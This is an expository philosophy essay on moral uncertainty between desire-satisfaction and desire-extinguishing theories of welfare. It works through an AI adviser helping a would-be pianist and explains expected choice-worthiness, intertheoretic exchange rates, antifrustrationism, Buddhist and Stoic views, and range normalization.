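# Comparing desire-satisfaction and desire-extinguishing theories of welfare on a common scale

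## Uncertainty between two theories of what desires are worth

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and part of their disagreement is about desire. Many accept the *satisfaction theory*, the view that a fulfilled desire adds to welfare and a frustrated one subtracts from it. Others accept the *extinguishing theory*, the view that desire is itself the problem and that no desire adds to welfare, so a person is best off once desire has ceased. Anyone who acts for another person's good may have to choose between these theories while the disagreement is unresolved.

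Suppose an AI system advises a woman who badly wants to become a concert pianist but has made no progress so far. It can help her succeed through better teaching and opportunities to perform (*fulfil*). It can help her lose the desire, so that a life without concerts no longer feels lacking to her (*extinguish*). Or it can do neither, and she will go on wanting a career she won't have (*leave*). To keep the case simple, suppose that fulfil and extinguish would each certainly work, that they require the same resources, and that nothing is at stake except how this desire affects her welfare.

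On the satisfaction theory, she gains only if she reaches the stage. Losing the wish would spare her frustration, but it would also remove a desire whose fulfilment could have made her life better, so fulfil beats extinguish. On the extinguishing theory, she gains nothing by fulfilling the desire. Versions of that theory differ over how bad it is to have a desire that is satisfied, but on an intermediate version, a woman who wants the concerts and gets them is somewhat worse off than one who doesn't want them, so extinguish beats fulfil. Leave comes last on both theories.

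### Weighing theories by credence

The system could know everything about the woman, including her talent and her chances, and still not know what to do. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use the title phrase for this kind of doubt, which comes from unresolved moral or evaluative questions and would remain even if all the facts were known.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) uses two quantities to describe a decision made under uncertainty between theories. *Credence* is the agent's degree of belief in a theory, a number between 0 and 1. If the system's credence in the satisfaction theory is p, its credence in the extinguishing theory is 1 − p. *Choice-worthiness* is the strength of the reasons for an option according to one theory. The paper counts every kind of reason, including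 prudential ones, so a theory of welfare can supply the choice-worthiness values when only welfare is at stake.

The rule that philosophers most often propose for combining the two is *maximizing expected choice-worthiness*, or MEC. For each option, the agent multiplies its choice-worthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total:

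expected choice-worthiness of A = Σ (credence in theory T) × (choice-worthiness of A according to T)

For the pianist the sum has two terms. Say that fulfil, extinguish and leave score 1, 0 and −1 on the satisfaction theory, and −0.5, 0 and −1 on the extinguishing theory. The figures are purely illustrative. With p = 0.6:

- fulfil: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0.4
- extinguish: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0 = 0

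Leave scores −1, so the system should help her to the stage.

The argument for taking an average starts from ordinary uncertainty about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, by Tarsney, Thomas and MacAskill (2024), describes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and she cannot find out which. If a perfect cure is worth 100, a partial one 90 and death −100, then A has an expected value of 90, while B and C have an expected value of 0 each. She ought to prescribe A, even though she is certain that either B or C would have been better. If she simply chose the drug most likely to be best, she would never pick A, because she would be ignoring how much is at stake if things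 go wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that doubt about moral theories deserves the same treatment. One objection is that a theory of welfare, unlike the result of a drug trial, is necessarily true if it is true at all, so there are no chances to average over. They reply with the example of a bet on the thousandth decimal digit of π. Whether that digit is a 7 is also a matter of necessity, yet someone who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is. This seems right as far as it goes, but the pianist's 1 and −0.5 come from two different theories, unlike the doctor's 90 and 100, which measure one thing on one scale. Nothing so far establishes how a unit on one theory's scale compares with a unit on the other's.

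### The missing common unit

A theory's numbers usually come from how it ranks gambles. Suppose that, on the extinguishing theory, fulfil for certain is exactly as choice-worthy as a coin toss between extinguish and leave. Then the value of fulfil must be halfway between the values of the other two. If we set extinguish at 0 and leave at −1, fulfil is −0.5. But the 0 and the −1 are arbitrary, and setting extinguish at 50, leave at 30 and fulfil at 40 would represent the same theory.

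In general, if a theory ranks all options, including gambles, and the ranking meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility, then numbers of this kind exist, but they are not unique. If a function CW represents the theory, so does a × CW + b, for any positive a and any b. MacAskill and colleagues call this an interval scale. Temperature is a familiar example, since Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zero points and degree sizes but measure the same temperatures. Every such change of scale preserves the ratios between differences. On the extinguishing theory as just described, the step from leave to fulfil is as large as the step from fulfil to extinguish, whichever of these scales one uses. The procedure makes no use of the satisfaction theory, so it cannot relate the two theories.

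Economists met the same problem when comparing preferences between people. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has preferences over coffee and tea, and Bob, who has preferences over beer and vodka. Each has a utility function with an arbitrary unit, so the two functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference is twice as strong as Bob's. Closely related theories can raise the same problem. The online essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* quotes Tarsney's example of hedonistic and preference utilitarianism, which is close to the present case because the two theories agree about everything in morality except whether value lies in pleasure and pain or in preferences.

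The gap matters because the choice of unit can change the decision. If we multiply the extinguishing theory's numbers by ten, which changes nothing in the theory, fulfil scores −5, extinguish 0 and leave −10. The expected choice-worthiness of fulfil is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4, so extinguish, still at 0, ranks highest. The system's credences and the woman's situation are the same as before, but the system now ought to help her give up the piano.

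The *exchange rate*, k, is the number of units of the satisfaction theory that one unit of the extinguishing theory is worth after scaling. In this example, fulfil scores 0.6 − 0.2k, so the system should help her succeed if k is below 3 and help her stop wanting if k is above 3.

Moving the zero point of the extinguishing theory's scale, however, does not change the choice. Adding 100 to each of the theory's numbers raises all three options' totals by 0.4 × 100 = 40, so the differences between them stay the same.

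| Option | Numbers as first written | Extinguishing theory × 10 | Extinguishing theory + 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| fulfil | 0.4 | −1.4 | 40.4 |
| extinguish | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| leave | −1 | −4.6 | 39 |
| MEC picks | fulfil | extinguish | fulfil |

MEC requires the system to compare only differences in welfare across the two theories: whether the gap between fulfilling the woman's wish and extinguishing it is larger if the satisfaction theory is true or if its rival is. The system need not compare absolute positions, such as whether the woman who has lost her wish is better off on one theory than on the other. MacAskill and colleagues call the comparison of differences unit-comparability and the comparison of absolute positions level-comparability. Some philosophers reject even unit-comparability, and Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, describes them as sceptics about any rational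 hedging between rival theories.

### Equal say

If the theories do not supply k, one proposal is to set it by the principle of *equal say*, which holds that theories in which an agent has equal credence should have equal influence on her decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the principle more generally, giving each theory a say in proportion to its probability. The philosopher Ted Lockhart, who proposed an early rule of this kind, compared it to an election in which every qualified voter's ballot counts the same, however strongly the voter feels.

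The principle's appeal is easiest to see in scales that violate it, which can look harmless yet give one theory almost all the influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider total utilitarianism, on which the sum of everyone's welfare matters, and average utilitarianism, on which welfare per person matters. Suppose an agent sets the scale so that the two theories agree about worlds with one inhabitant. In the actual world, with its billions of people, a choice that affects population size then has huge stakes on the total view and tiny ones on the average view. The total view therefore determines nearly every such choice, even for an agent who finds the average view far more credible. If the agent instead sets the scale so that the theories agree about worlds of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the average view determines nearly every choice.

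In their other case, an agent has 99.9999 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.0001 per cent in a view on which one must not lie unless the lie brings a benefit as great as saving 10<sup>100</sup> lives. If the two views agree about the value of a life, as seems natural, she should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives.

The same can happen in the pianist's case. Suppose the system is 99 per cent sure of the satisfaction theory and k is 200. Fulfil then scores 0.99 − 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = −0.01, just below extinguish. A one per cent credence that desire is bad for people would be enough to make the system favour extinguishing her ambition, and most other people's too.

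Andrew Sepielli objects that fairness is the wrong idea here. As MacAskill and colleagues report his point, one cannot be unfair to a theory as one can to a person. Unlike a voter who always loses, a theory has no interests, so nobody wrongs it when the calculation goes against it. If a theory implies that little is at stake in a decision, an honest representation of the theory should show that. The objection matters in the pianist's case because unfulfilled wanting, if the extinguishing theory is true, could be far worse than anything the satisfaction theory counts as bad. In that case k really is large, and an agent who shrinks it for the sake of balance misdescribes what she risks.

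MacAskill and colleagues accept this only for theories that really do compare. Where there is no fact about how the two scales relate, they argue, it is meaningless to say that one theory has higher stakes in general, and there is no true comparison for Sepielli's honest representation to capture. The agent still has to choose, and a scale that favours neither theory is at least not arbitrary in the way a randomly chosen one would be. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that giving theories equal say may have no bearing on how the theories actually compare, and admit that they disagree among themselves about this.

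### What a common scale is for

How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the scale is for. *Normalizing* theories means choosing the numbers for each so that they all lie on one scale, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three purposes for doing this.

A normalization can be read as a claim about how the theories truly compare. If so, there is a right answer to how bad the pianist's fulfilled desire is if the extinguishing theory is true, compared with how good it is if the satisfaction theory is true. A method that gives k = 1 is then either correct or mistaken.

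An agent may also grant that a true rate of exchange between the theories may exist but decline to act on it, because otherwise a theory on which nearly every decision has enormous stakes would determine her choices even if she gave it very little credence. Similarly, a "utility monster" is someone with preferences so strong that a society counting them in full would end up serving nobody else. The society may decide to give those preferences less weight without denying how strong they are.

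A common scale can instead be a convention for theories that cannot be compared. Range voting works like this on one understanding. Every voter scores the candidates between the same two limits, without any assumption about whose feelings are strongest. The scale is a way to reach a decision that supporters of both theories could call even-handed.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not choose between these purposes, since they set out only to rank the statistical methods. An agent that has to advise the pianist must choose. If k is a convention, Sepielli's objection has little force, and a method should be judged by whether it treats the two theories evenly. If k is a corrective, the agent must explain why it would knowingly act on a rate other than the true one. If k is a fact, treating the theories evenly is irrelevant, and the agent needs evidence about the theories themselves. It might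 find some here, because the satisfaction theory and the middling extinguishing theory both imply that it is worse for the pianist to go on wanting in vain than to have no such desire.

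## What each theory says about a fulfilled, an extinguished and a frustrated desire

The two theories differ on the value to the pianist of wanting concerts and getting them, and each has several versions. Satisfaction theorists disagree about the value of losing a desire, and on some versions of the extinguishing theory, a fulfilled desire is not bad.

### The satisfaction theory

Heathwood says in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that nearly everyone who holds the satisfaction theory agrees that stronger desires count for more. On the standard version, it is enough that the desired thing happens. If the pianist wants one of her recordings to console a stranger, and it does, she is better off even if she never finds out.

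The theory needs some limit on which desires count. In one of Heathwood's examples, a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. She has to cancel the trip, so the snow does her no good when it falls. Most desire theorists therefore count only desires for things people want for their own sake. The running example assumes that the pianist wants the concerts in this way, and would want them even if they brought her no money or fame.

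Heathwood also separates what is good in itself from what is good overall. He imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Many theorists handle such cases by counting only the desires a person would have if she knew all the facts. Heathwood replies more simply that the pie is good in itself for him but bad overall, because the illness it causes will frustrate many of his other desires. This distinction also matters a good deal for reading Buddhist texts on desire.

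One argument for the theory starts from a principle Heathwood takes from Peter Railton, that what is good for someone must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how one could benefit a person by giving her things she will never care about. Wanting something is the most obvious way of finding it attractive, so the principle ties welfare to desire. It implies that a woman who has stopped wanting concerts would gain nothing from them, but it doesn't settle whether losing the desire made her life better or worse.

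A desire-satisfaction theory needs a rule for adding up desires. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, divides a life into episodes in which a person has a desire and either gets what she wants or does not. The value of an episode is the desire's intensity times its duration, counted as positive if the desire is satisfied and negative if it is frustrated. The value of the life is the sum of these values. At a single moment, duration is not a factor, so welfare is the total intensity of the satisfied desires minus the total intensity of the frustrated ones. Skow later lets satisfaction range from 1 (complete satisfaction) to −1 (complete frustration).

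Other desire theorists, as Heathwood explains, look to a person's desires about her whole life instead of adding up how her individual desires fare. They hold that the best life for her is the one she most wants to lead. The two approaches can conflict, because someone may prefer a life that contains less satisfaction. If the pianist would rather spend her life trying and failing at the piano than be content without it, leave is better than extinguish on the whole-life version but worse on the additive version.

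### Whether new desires count

If welfare is a sum, a person gains whenever she acquires a new desire and it is satisfied. *Proactive* versions of the satisfaction theory accept this, while *reactive* versions hold that a person benefits only from the satisfaction of desires she already has. In 1989 the political theorist Brian Barry summed up the reactive view in the slogan that we should favour making desires satisfied but be neutral about making satisfied desires. He adapted it from a slogan about population, that we should make people happy but have no reason to make happy people.

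Two well-known cases favour the reactive view. Derek Parfit imagines injecting someone with a drug whose only effect is that she wakes every morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. On a proactive theory the injection improves her life a little every day, which Parfit finds implausible. Christoph Fehige imagines that we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and then give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. It is hard to believe that this benefits her.

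Both cases reflect the more general idea that we satisfy a desire by changing the world to fit it, and that changing the desire to fit the world looks like cheating. The philosopher Connie Rosati adds that what a person would want after hypnosis or brain surgery may be as alien to her as things she could never care about, because someone has altered her to suit it.

The proactive view has good cases too. Introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby that she will come to love seems to be a kindness. Most people also think that death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the decades ahead. A proactive theorist can explain this by the fulfilled desires the baby would have had, while a reactive theorist has little to explain it with. Finally, giving someone a desire that is bound to be frustrated surely harms her, so it would be odd if giving her one that is bound to be fulfilled did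 not benefit her.

Hemmerich (2023), in *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, objects that proactive theories make welfare too easy to gain. On these theories, an adult becomes better off by forming the desire to live past the age of five, which is already satisfied. Hemmerich insists that people do have desires like this. As a schoolboy he heard about Euler's identity, an equation linking several basic mathematical constants, and wanted it to be true. He says he still wants this, although he learned the proofs long ago. If such desires are possible, proactive theories imply that a person could improve her life by forming many of them.

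The main difficulty for the reactive view is stating it without contradiction. Suppose a hypnotist makes a man want a harpsichord. Once he wants it, giving him one benefits him. A friend who hears about the plan beforehand and orders the harpsichord early also benefits him. So the new desire counts. But then a hypnotist who both creates and satisfies the desire has apparently given the man one more satisfied desire that counts, which the reactive view denies.

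A reactive theorist could reply that desires count only once they exist, but then someone who saves for an old age she doesn't yet care about does nothing for herself. Or the theorist could say that a desire counts for everyone except the person who is deciding whether to create it. The friend and the hypnotist would then both be right, which is strange because they disagree about how well the same man's life is going.

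The pianist already has her desire, so proactive and reactive theorists agree that fulfil benefits her. They may disagree about extinguish. On the additive version, if she loses the wish, she has neither a satisfied nor a frustrated desire, so extinguish scores 0. A strict reactive theorist may instead judge her life by the desire she has now. Extinguish would then score −1, the same as leave, because the concerts never happen whether or not she still wants them. The model below therefore makes an assumption in extinguish's favour by scoring it 0.

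### Scoring by proportion

Some satisfaction theorists measure welfare by the proportion of a person's desires that are satisfied, weighted by strength. This measure is appealing because a new frustrated desire always seems bad for the person who has it, but it would not lower a total that counts only satisfied desires.

Suppose the pianist has nine other desires, each as strong as her ambition, and six of them are satisfied. Her score is 6/10 if she goes on wanting concerts in vain, 7/10 if she gets them, and 6/9, or about 0.67, if she stops wanting them. Extinguish is therefore two thirds of the way from leave to fulfil, and two thirds is also the share of her other desires that are satisfied. These two fractions are always equal when all the desires are equally strong. On the additive version, by contrast, extinguish is halfway between leave and fulfil whatever else she wants.

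This has odd consequences. If all the woman's other desires are satisfied, losing her ambition is exactly as good for her as achieving it. If none of them is satisfied, losing it does her no good, because she scores zero either way. And if the concerts are the only thing she wants, extinguishing that desire leaves her with no desires, and the proportion is 0/0, which is undefined.

Hemmerich raises a related objection with the case of Anna, who is severely depressed. She has lost every desire except to lie in bed all day, which she does. On the proportional view, she scores 1, the highest possible. On the additive version, her welfare is also positive, but small, because she has only one satisfied desire.

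### Antifrustrationism and its price

The best-known extinguishing theory in recent philosophy grew out of the same puzzles. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues for what he calls *antifrustrationism*, the view that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no such preference are equally good. *Preference* here means much the same as desire. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* quotes him as writing, "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

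*Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes the rival position as the view that satisfied preferences are good, frustrated ones are bad, and the good can offset the bad. Fehige accepts only that frustrated preferences are bad. On his view, if the pianist never reaches the stage, no number of other successes can make up for it.

Peter Singer once tentatively proposed a similar view and explained it with a ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference only cancels that debit, so the balance never rises above zero.

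On Fehige's view, once the hypnotist has made the man want a harpsichord, the man is worse off until he gets one, so anyone who gives him one makes him better off. If the hypnotist both creates the desire and satisfies it, the man ends up exactly as well off as he was before. The same is true in the red tree case. Reactive theorists want both of these verdicts but struggle to combine them, whereas Fehige derives them from a single claim about value, which is a real advantage of his view.

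The desire-extinguishing theory has pessimistic implications. If satisfaction never adds anything, a perfectly satisfied life is no better for the person who lives it than never having existed, and a life with one weak frustrated wish is worse. Fehige accepts this. Most people don't, and it is probably the main reason for having low credence in the theory. Singer tried to soften the result by allowing each life some frustration before its value falls below zero, but Hemmerich reports that he conceded this allowance seems ad hoc. The allowance only moves the zero point, so it makes no difference to the pianist and matters only for whether a life is worth starting.

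Hemmerich also objects that on antifrustrationism Anna is again as well off as anyone can be, since she has no frustrated desires. Another of Hemmerich's objections concerns Beth, a prisoner who badly wants to be free. She can try to escape through a tunnel, with a small risk of failure, or take a pill that is certain to remove her desire for freedom. Her other desires would fare equally well in or out of prison. On antifrustrationism, losing a frustrated desire is just as good as satisfying it. Since the pill carries no risk, the theory implies that Beth should take it, which Hemmerich calls absurd.

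The result is unattractive, but the case may not test intuitions about welfare alone. Many people think that freedom matters whether or not anyone wants it, or that a person owes it to herself not to give up in this way. If these beliefs explain the reaction to Beth's pill, we learn less from it about the value of satisfied desires. Anna's case is harder to explain away, because the problem seems to lie in her welfare.

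Hemmerich gives a formula for each of these ways of scoring a life. Leaving out his treatment of aversions, let d be the strength of a desire and s the degree to which it is satisfied, from 0 to 1. For the pianist with nine other desires of strength 1, six of them satisfied, the formulas give these totals:

| Way of scoring | Formula | fulfil | extinguish | leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires only | Σ d·s | 7 | 6 | 6 |
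| Satisfied minus frustrated | Σ d·s − Σ d·(1 − s) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Proportion satisfied | Σ d·s ÷ Σ d | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Antifrustrationism | −Σ d·(1 − s) | −3 | −3 | −4 |

Fulfilling a desire ranks first in every row, though under antifrustrationism it ties with extinguishing it. Extinguishing a desire would be strictly better only if there were something wrong with a desire even when it is fulfilled.

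### Buddhist, Schopenhauerian and Stoic accounts

Older traditions have often held something of this sort. Antifrustrationism resembles them, but it differs from each of them.

Framarin and Harris (2021), in *Pleasure, Desire, and Welfare in Buddhist and Hindu Texts*, collect passages that generally present desire as harmful. The Buddhist poet Aśvaghoṣa compares pleasure to firewood because it makes the fire of desire burn higher and never puts it out. In the Bhagavadgītā, a Hindu scripture, pleasure leads to desire, desire to anger, and anger to a confusion that ruins a person. According to the Noble Truths, the core of the Buddha's teaching, craving causes suffering, and suffering ends when craving does.

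It is less clear what has to end. One classical debate concerned the Buddha, who went on teaching for decades after his awakening. If all action requires desire, he must have wanted something. The Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti replied that the Buddha acted out of compassion. An opponent could object that compassion is itself a desire. Dharmakīrti's answer, which Framarin and Harris take from a study by John Taber, is that "desire" usually refers to motivation that rests on ignorance, such as the false belief that things last or that they belong to a self. Compassion involves no such error, so even if it is a desire in a broader sense, there is nothing wrong with it. The Hindu philosopher Maṇḍanamiśra made a similar distinction between desire and the "mere wishing" of someone who seeks liberation.

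So a reader of these texts can say that all desire should end while other kinds of motivation remain, or that only desire rooted in ignorance should end. The difference matters in practice to an adviser. If the pianist believes that a career will make her permanently happy, her ambition rests on the kind of mistake Dharmakīrti had in mind. If she loves the music and knows how short careers are, it may not. In that case, the second reading gives no reason to end her desire, and fulfilling it might even be good for her.

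Another question is whether desire is bad in itself or only because of its effects. Framarin and Harris point out that most of the harms described in the texts are effects: pain when a desire is frustrated, anger, addiction and further rebirths. A reader could accept all these warnings and still think that satisfying a desire is good in itself but always leads to greater harm, as in Heathwood's cherry pie example on a much larger scale. Such a reader holds the satisfaction theory and is pessimistic about the effects of desire.

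Framarin and Harris conclude that much of both traditions is compatible with both a desire theory of welfare and hedonism (the view that only pleasure is good in itself), but committed to neither. They compare the people who wrote these texts to doctors who agree that a patient's pain needs treatment and have no reason to debate why pain is bad. If that is right, the large number of texts that condemn desire is weak evidence for the extinguishing theory. Much of their content is evidence about consequences, which belongs in the estimate of how the pianist's life would go after fulfilling or extinguishing the desire, whichever theory of welfare is true.

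On the reading on which all desire is bad in itself, even a satisfied desire is bad, whereas Fehige has no objection to one. The two views also differ on the Buddha's compassion. He wished all beings to be free from suffering, and they are not. On Fehige's antifrustrationism, this is an enormous frustrated preference and bad for the Buddha, whereas on Dharmakīrti's account there is no fault in it.

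The nineteenth-century philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer comes closer to Fehige on one point. He held that satisfaction only releases us from the pain of wanting, so it brings us back to zero and never above it. But Schopenhauer thought that wanting hurts even when it is later satisfied, and that satisfaction soon gives way to boredom or another want. His complaint is about how wanting and satisfaction feel, whereas Fehige's view concerns whether preferences come true and would apply equally to a preference that caused no discomfort.

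The Stoics thought that virtue is the only good, and that craving wealth or fame involves a false judgment about what is good. On this view, the pianist who craves success and achieves it is as mistaken as the one who craves it and fails. The first will be elated and the second distressed, and the Stoics regarded both states as disorders of the mind. But they did not want all motivation to cease, since a wise person still wishes for virtue and may choose health over sickness without making her happiness depend on it. Unlike Fehige, they judged a desire by the belief behind it and did not treat frustration as the basic evil.

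### The value model

From here on, the model has one desire of strength 1 and three options: fulfil it, extinguish it or leave it frustrated. For the satisfaction theory, the model uses the additive version, which subtracts frustrated desires from satisfied ones and is also Skow's rule for a single moment. A fulfilled desire therefore counts +1, no desire counts 0, and a frustrated desire counts −1. On the extinguishing theory, a frustrated desire counts −1, no desire counts 0, and a fulfilled desire counts −c, where c is between 0 and 1.

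| | fulfil | extinguish | leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction theory | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Extinguishing theory | −c | 0 | −1 |

The number c measures how much of the badness of a frustrated desire remains when the desire is fulfilled. The illustrative scores for the pianist earlier had c = 0.5. Fehige's view and Singer's ledger have c = 0. The *pure cessation view* is at the other extreme, with c = 1, and holds that a desire is equally bad for a person whatever its outcome.

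The older views are harder to place, and readers who interpret the texts differently will choose different numbers. If all desire is bad in itself, c is above 0. It is probably also below 1, since both Buddhist and Hindu authors treat losing what one wants as a further source of pain.

| View | A fulfilled desire, compared with none | c |
|---|---|---|
| Antifrustrationism; Singer's ledger | equally good | 0 |
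| Schopenhauer | relief, but after painful wanting and before boredom | 0 at the moment of relief, higher over a life |
| Buddhist, all desire bad in itself | worse | between 0 and 1 |
| Buddhist, only ignorant desire bad in itself | worse if it rests on a mistake | between 0 and 1 for such desires only |
| Buddhist, desire bad only in its effects | better in itself | none, as this is a satisfaction theory |
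| Stoic, on craving for outward success | as bad as frustration | close to 1 |
| Pure cessation view | as bad as frustration | 1 |

An adviser who can't decide between versions of the extinguishing theory may use an average, provided she treats a frustrated desire as equally bad on all of them. If she splits her credence in the extinguishing theory evenly between Fehige's view and the pure cessation view, c is 0.5.

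### The decision rule

With credence p in the satisfaction theory and an exchange rate of k, the expected choice-worthiness of each option is:

- fulfil: p × 1 + (1 − p) × k × (−c) = p − (1 − p)kc
- extinguish: 0
- leave: −p − (1 − p)k

Leave always loses to extinguish, so the choice is between fulfil and extinguish. Fulfil is better when p is greater than (1 − p)kc. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the rule:

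**fulfil rather than extinguish when p/(1 − p) > k × c**

The left side is the odds that the satisfaction theory is true, which are 1.5 at p = 0.6. With c = 0.5, the system should therefore help the pianist succeed as long as k is below 3, as before. On the pure cessation view the limit on k falls to 1.5, and with c = 0.1 it rises to 15. For a given credence, the decision depends only on the product of k and c, so a mistake about how bad fulfilled desires are can distort it as much as a mistake about the exchange rate.

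At c = 0 the right side is zero, so fulfilling the desire is the better option for any positive credence in the satisfaction theory, however large k is. The theories no longer conflict, because a satisfaction theorist prefers fulfilling the woman's desire and an antifrustrationist is indifferent between fulfilling and extinguishing it. Someone whose only doubt is whether Fehige is right therefore doesn't need an exchange rate, as long as she is certain that the desire can be fulfilled.

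The theories conflict again when success is uncertain, as Beth's tunnel shows. Suppose an attempt to fulfil the desire succeeds with probability q and otherwise leaves it frustrated. On the satisfaction theory the attempt is worth q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. On antifrustrationism it is worth −(1 − q). With a 90 per cent chance of success these values are 0.8 and −0.1, and the attempt is better than the pill only when p/(1 − p) is greater than k/8. This 10 per cent risk of failure has the same effect on the choice as a c of 0.125 would have if success were certain.

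The same formula somewhat weakens Hemmerich's objection. If the tunnel has less than an even chance of success, 2q − 1 is negative, and a satisfaction theorist who adds up desires this way must also prefer the pill. Antifrustrationists differ only in preferring it even when the odds of escape are good.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, fulfilment is immediate, but a concert career takes years to achieve. Suppose the woman has forty years ahead of her and is frustrated for the first five, until she reaches the stage. If we multiply strength by duration, as Skow does, fulfil is worth 35 − 5 = 30 on the satisfaction theory, an average of 0.75 a year. On antifrustrationism it is worth −5, because of the five years of frustration. Extinguish is worth 0 if it works at once. So even at c = 0 the two theories give different rankings, and fulfil is the better option only when p/(1 − p)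 is greater than k/6.

Not every desire theorist would accept this calculation, since Heathwood notes that they disagree about whether the length of time a person has a desire matters at all. The calculation also depends on what the pianist wants. On Skow's account, someone who wants chocolate cake on her next birthday, and will get it, already has a satisfied desire. The pianist's years of waiting may count in her favour if she wants to be on stage at some point in her life and will be, but they count against her if she wants to be there now.

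Some desires end when they are fulfilled. A hungry person eats and stops wanting food, and someone who wants to play once in a famous hall may no longer want to the morning after. Fulfilling such a desire leads to the same state as extinguishing it, only later, so an extinguishing theorist can object only to the time in between. But the pianist will want to go on giving concerts for as long as she gives them, which is why −c is a reasonable score for her.

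The model also leaves out desires about desires. If the woman wants to stop caring about the piano, extinguishing the desire satisfies that wish and scores above 0 on the satisfaction theory. Desires about one's own welfare can lead to a contradiction. Skow considers a man whose ordinary desires give him a total of −6 and who also wants, with intensity 10, to be badly off. If that desire is satisfied, his total is 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his total is −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Skow avoids the contradiction by allowing a desire to be partly satisfied. It doesn't arise in the model because the only desire included is for a career.

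An extinguishing theorist has to say whether the end of a desire is valuable as an event or only because the desire is then absent. If each ending were valuable in itself, Kate could make herself better off by taking up a wish about the tree every morning and dropping it at noon, provided the ending added more to her welfare than the morning of wanting took away. This would be like Parfit's drug example, except that Kate would gain by dropping the desire rather than satisfying it. That is an odd result for a theory on which desire is the problem, so the model attaches no value to the event. Extinguish scores 0 because the woman no longer wants the concerts, and a woman who had never wanted them would also score 0.

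## Range normalization: equating the distance from worst to best

Economists had a rule for comparing preferences between people before philosophers began looking for one for comparing theories. This rule, the *zero-one rule*, sets each person's worst alternative at 0 and her best at 1, and places the others in between according to how strongly she prefers them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that no other comparison is possible if utility represents only the strength of preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* rejects this claim because other features of a utility function, such as its variance, can also set a common scale.

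Lockhart adapted the rule to moral theories in 2000 and called it the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. In any decision, the agent treats the best available option on each theory as equally right, and does the same for the worst. In practice, she divides each theory's numbers by the gap between its best and worst options, then applies MEC. If all the options are equally good on some theory, the gap is zero and she can't divide by it. This doesn't matter, because such a theory has no bearing on the choice.

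MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the rule with two theories in which an agent has equal credence. Options A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on the first theory, and 0, 90 and 100 on the second. If she averaged these raw scores, C would beat B by 50 to 49.5, and the first theory would hardly matter. If she first divides the second theory's scores by ten, B averages 9 and the other two average 5. B looks like a sensible compromise, since it is nearly the best option on both theories.

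### The pianist's case

On the satisfaction theory, the pianist's three options run from 1 (fulfil) to −1 (leave), a range of 2. On the extinguishing theory they run from 0 (extinguish) to −1 (leave), a range of 1. To make the ranges equal, the system has to double the extinguishing theory's numbers, so k = 2.

| | fulfil | extinguish | leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction theory | 1 | 0 | −1 |
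| Extinguishing theory with c = 1, doubled | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Extinguishing theory with c = 0.5, doubled | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The decision rule was to fulfil the desire when p/(1 − p) exceeds k × c, which is now 2c. On the pure cessation view (c = 1), the system should help the woman succeed only if its credence in the satisfaction theory exceeds 0.667. With c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. Each theory's second-best option is then exactly halfway between its best and its worst, so neither theory has an advantage and the system follows the one it finds more credible. With c = 0.1, a credence above 0.167 is enough.

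The extinguishing theory allows no positive value, so its scale is half as long as the satisfaction theory's. Range normalization stretches it to the same length, which makes each of its units count double.

Range normalization solves the problem of arbitrary units, because the result doesn't depend on the units in which each theory was originally stated. If the extinguishing theory's numbers were ten times as large, its range would be 10, each of its units would be worth 0.2 instead of 2, and the system would make the same choice.

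Range normalization also limits how far a theory can dominate because of the size of the values it assigns. Suppose a satisfaction theorist thinks that a fulfilled desire is worth 100 instead of 1, while a frustrated one is still worth −1. The satisfaction theory's range is then 101, so k rises to 101. On the pure cessation view, the credence needed for fulfil falls from 0.667 to 0.502, and no further increase could bring it below 0.5. A one per cent credence in the extinguishing theory, which decided the matter when k was 200, can no longer do so. With these three options and a fulfilled desire worth 1, k × c is at most 2, while the odds in favour of the satisfaction theory at p = 0.99 are 99.

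But the doubling is hard to justify if the theories have a true rate of exchange. Extinguishing theorists believe that a desire can at best do no harm, and this belief doesn't depend on their choice of units. After the doubling, a frustrated desire is twice as bad on the extinguishing theory as on the satisfaction theory, only because the two theories disagree about *fulfilled* desires.

### How the list of options changes the choice

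Lockhart's rule sets the scale using only the options in the decision at hand. Philosophers call this *narrow* normalization, a term from the economist Amartya Sen. *Broad* normalization sets the scale once, over all the decisions the agent might face.

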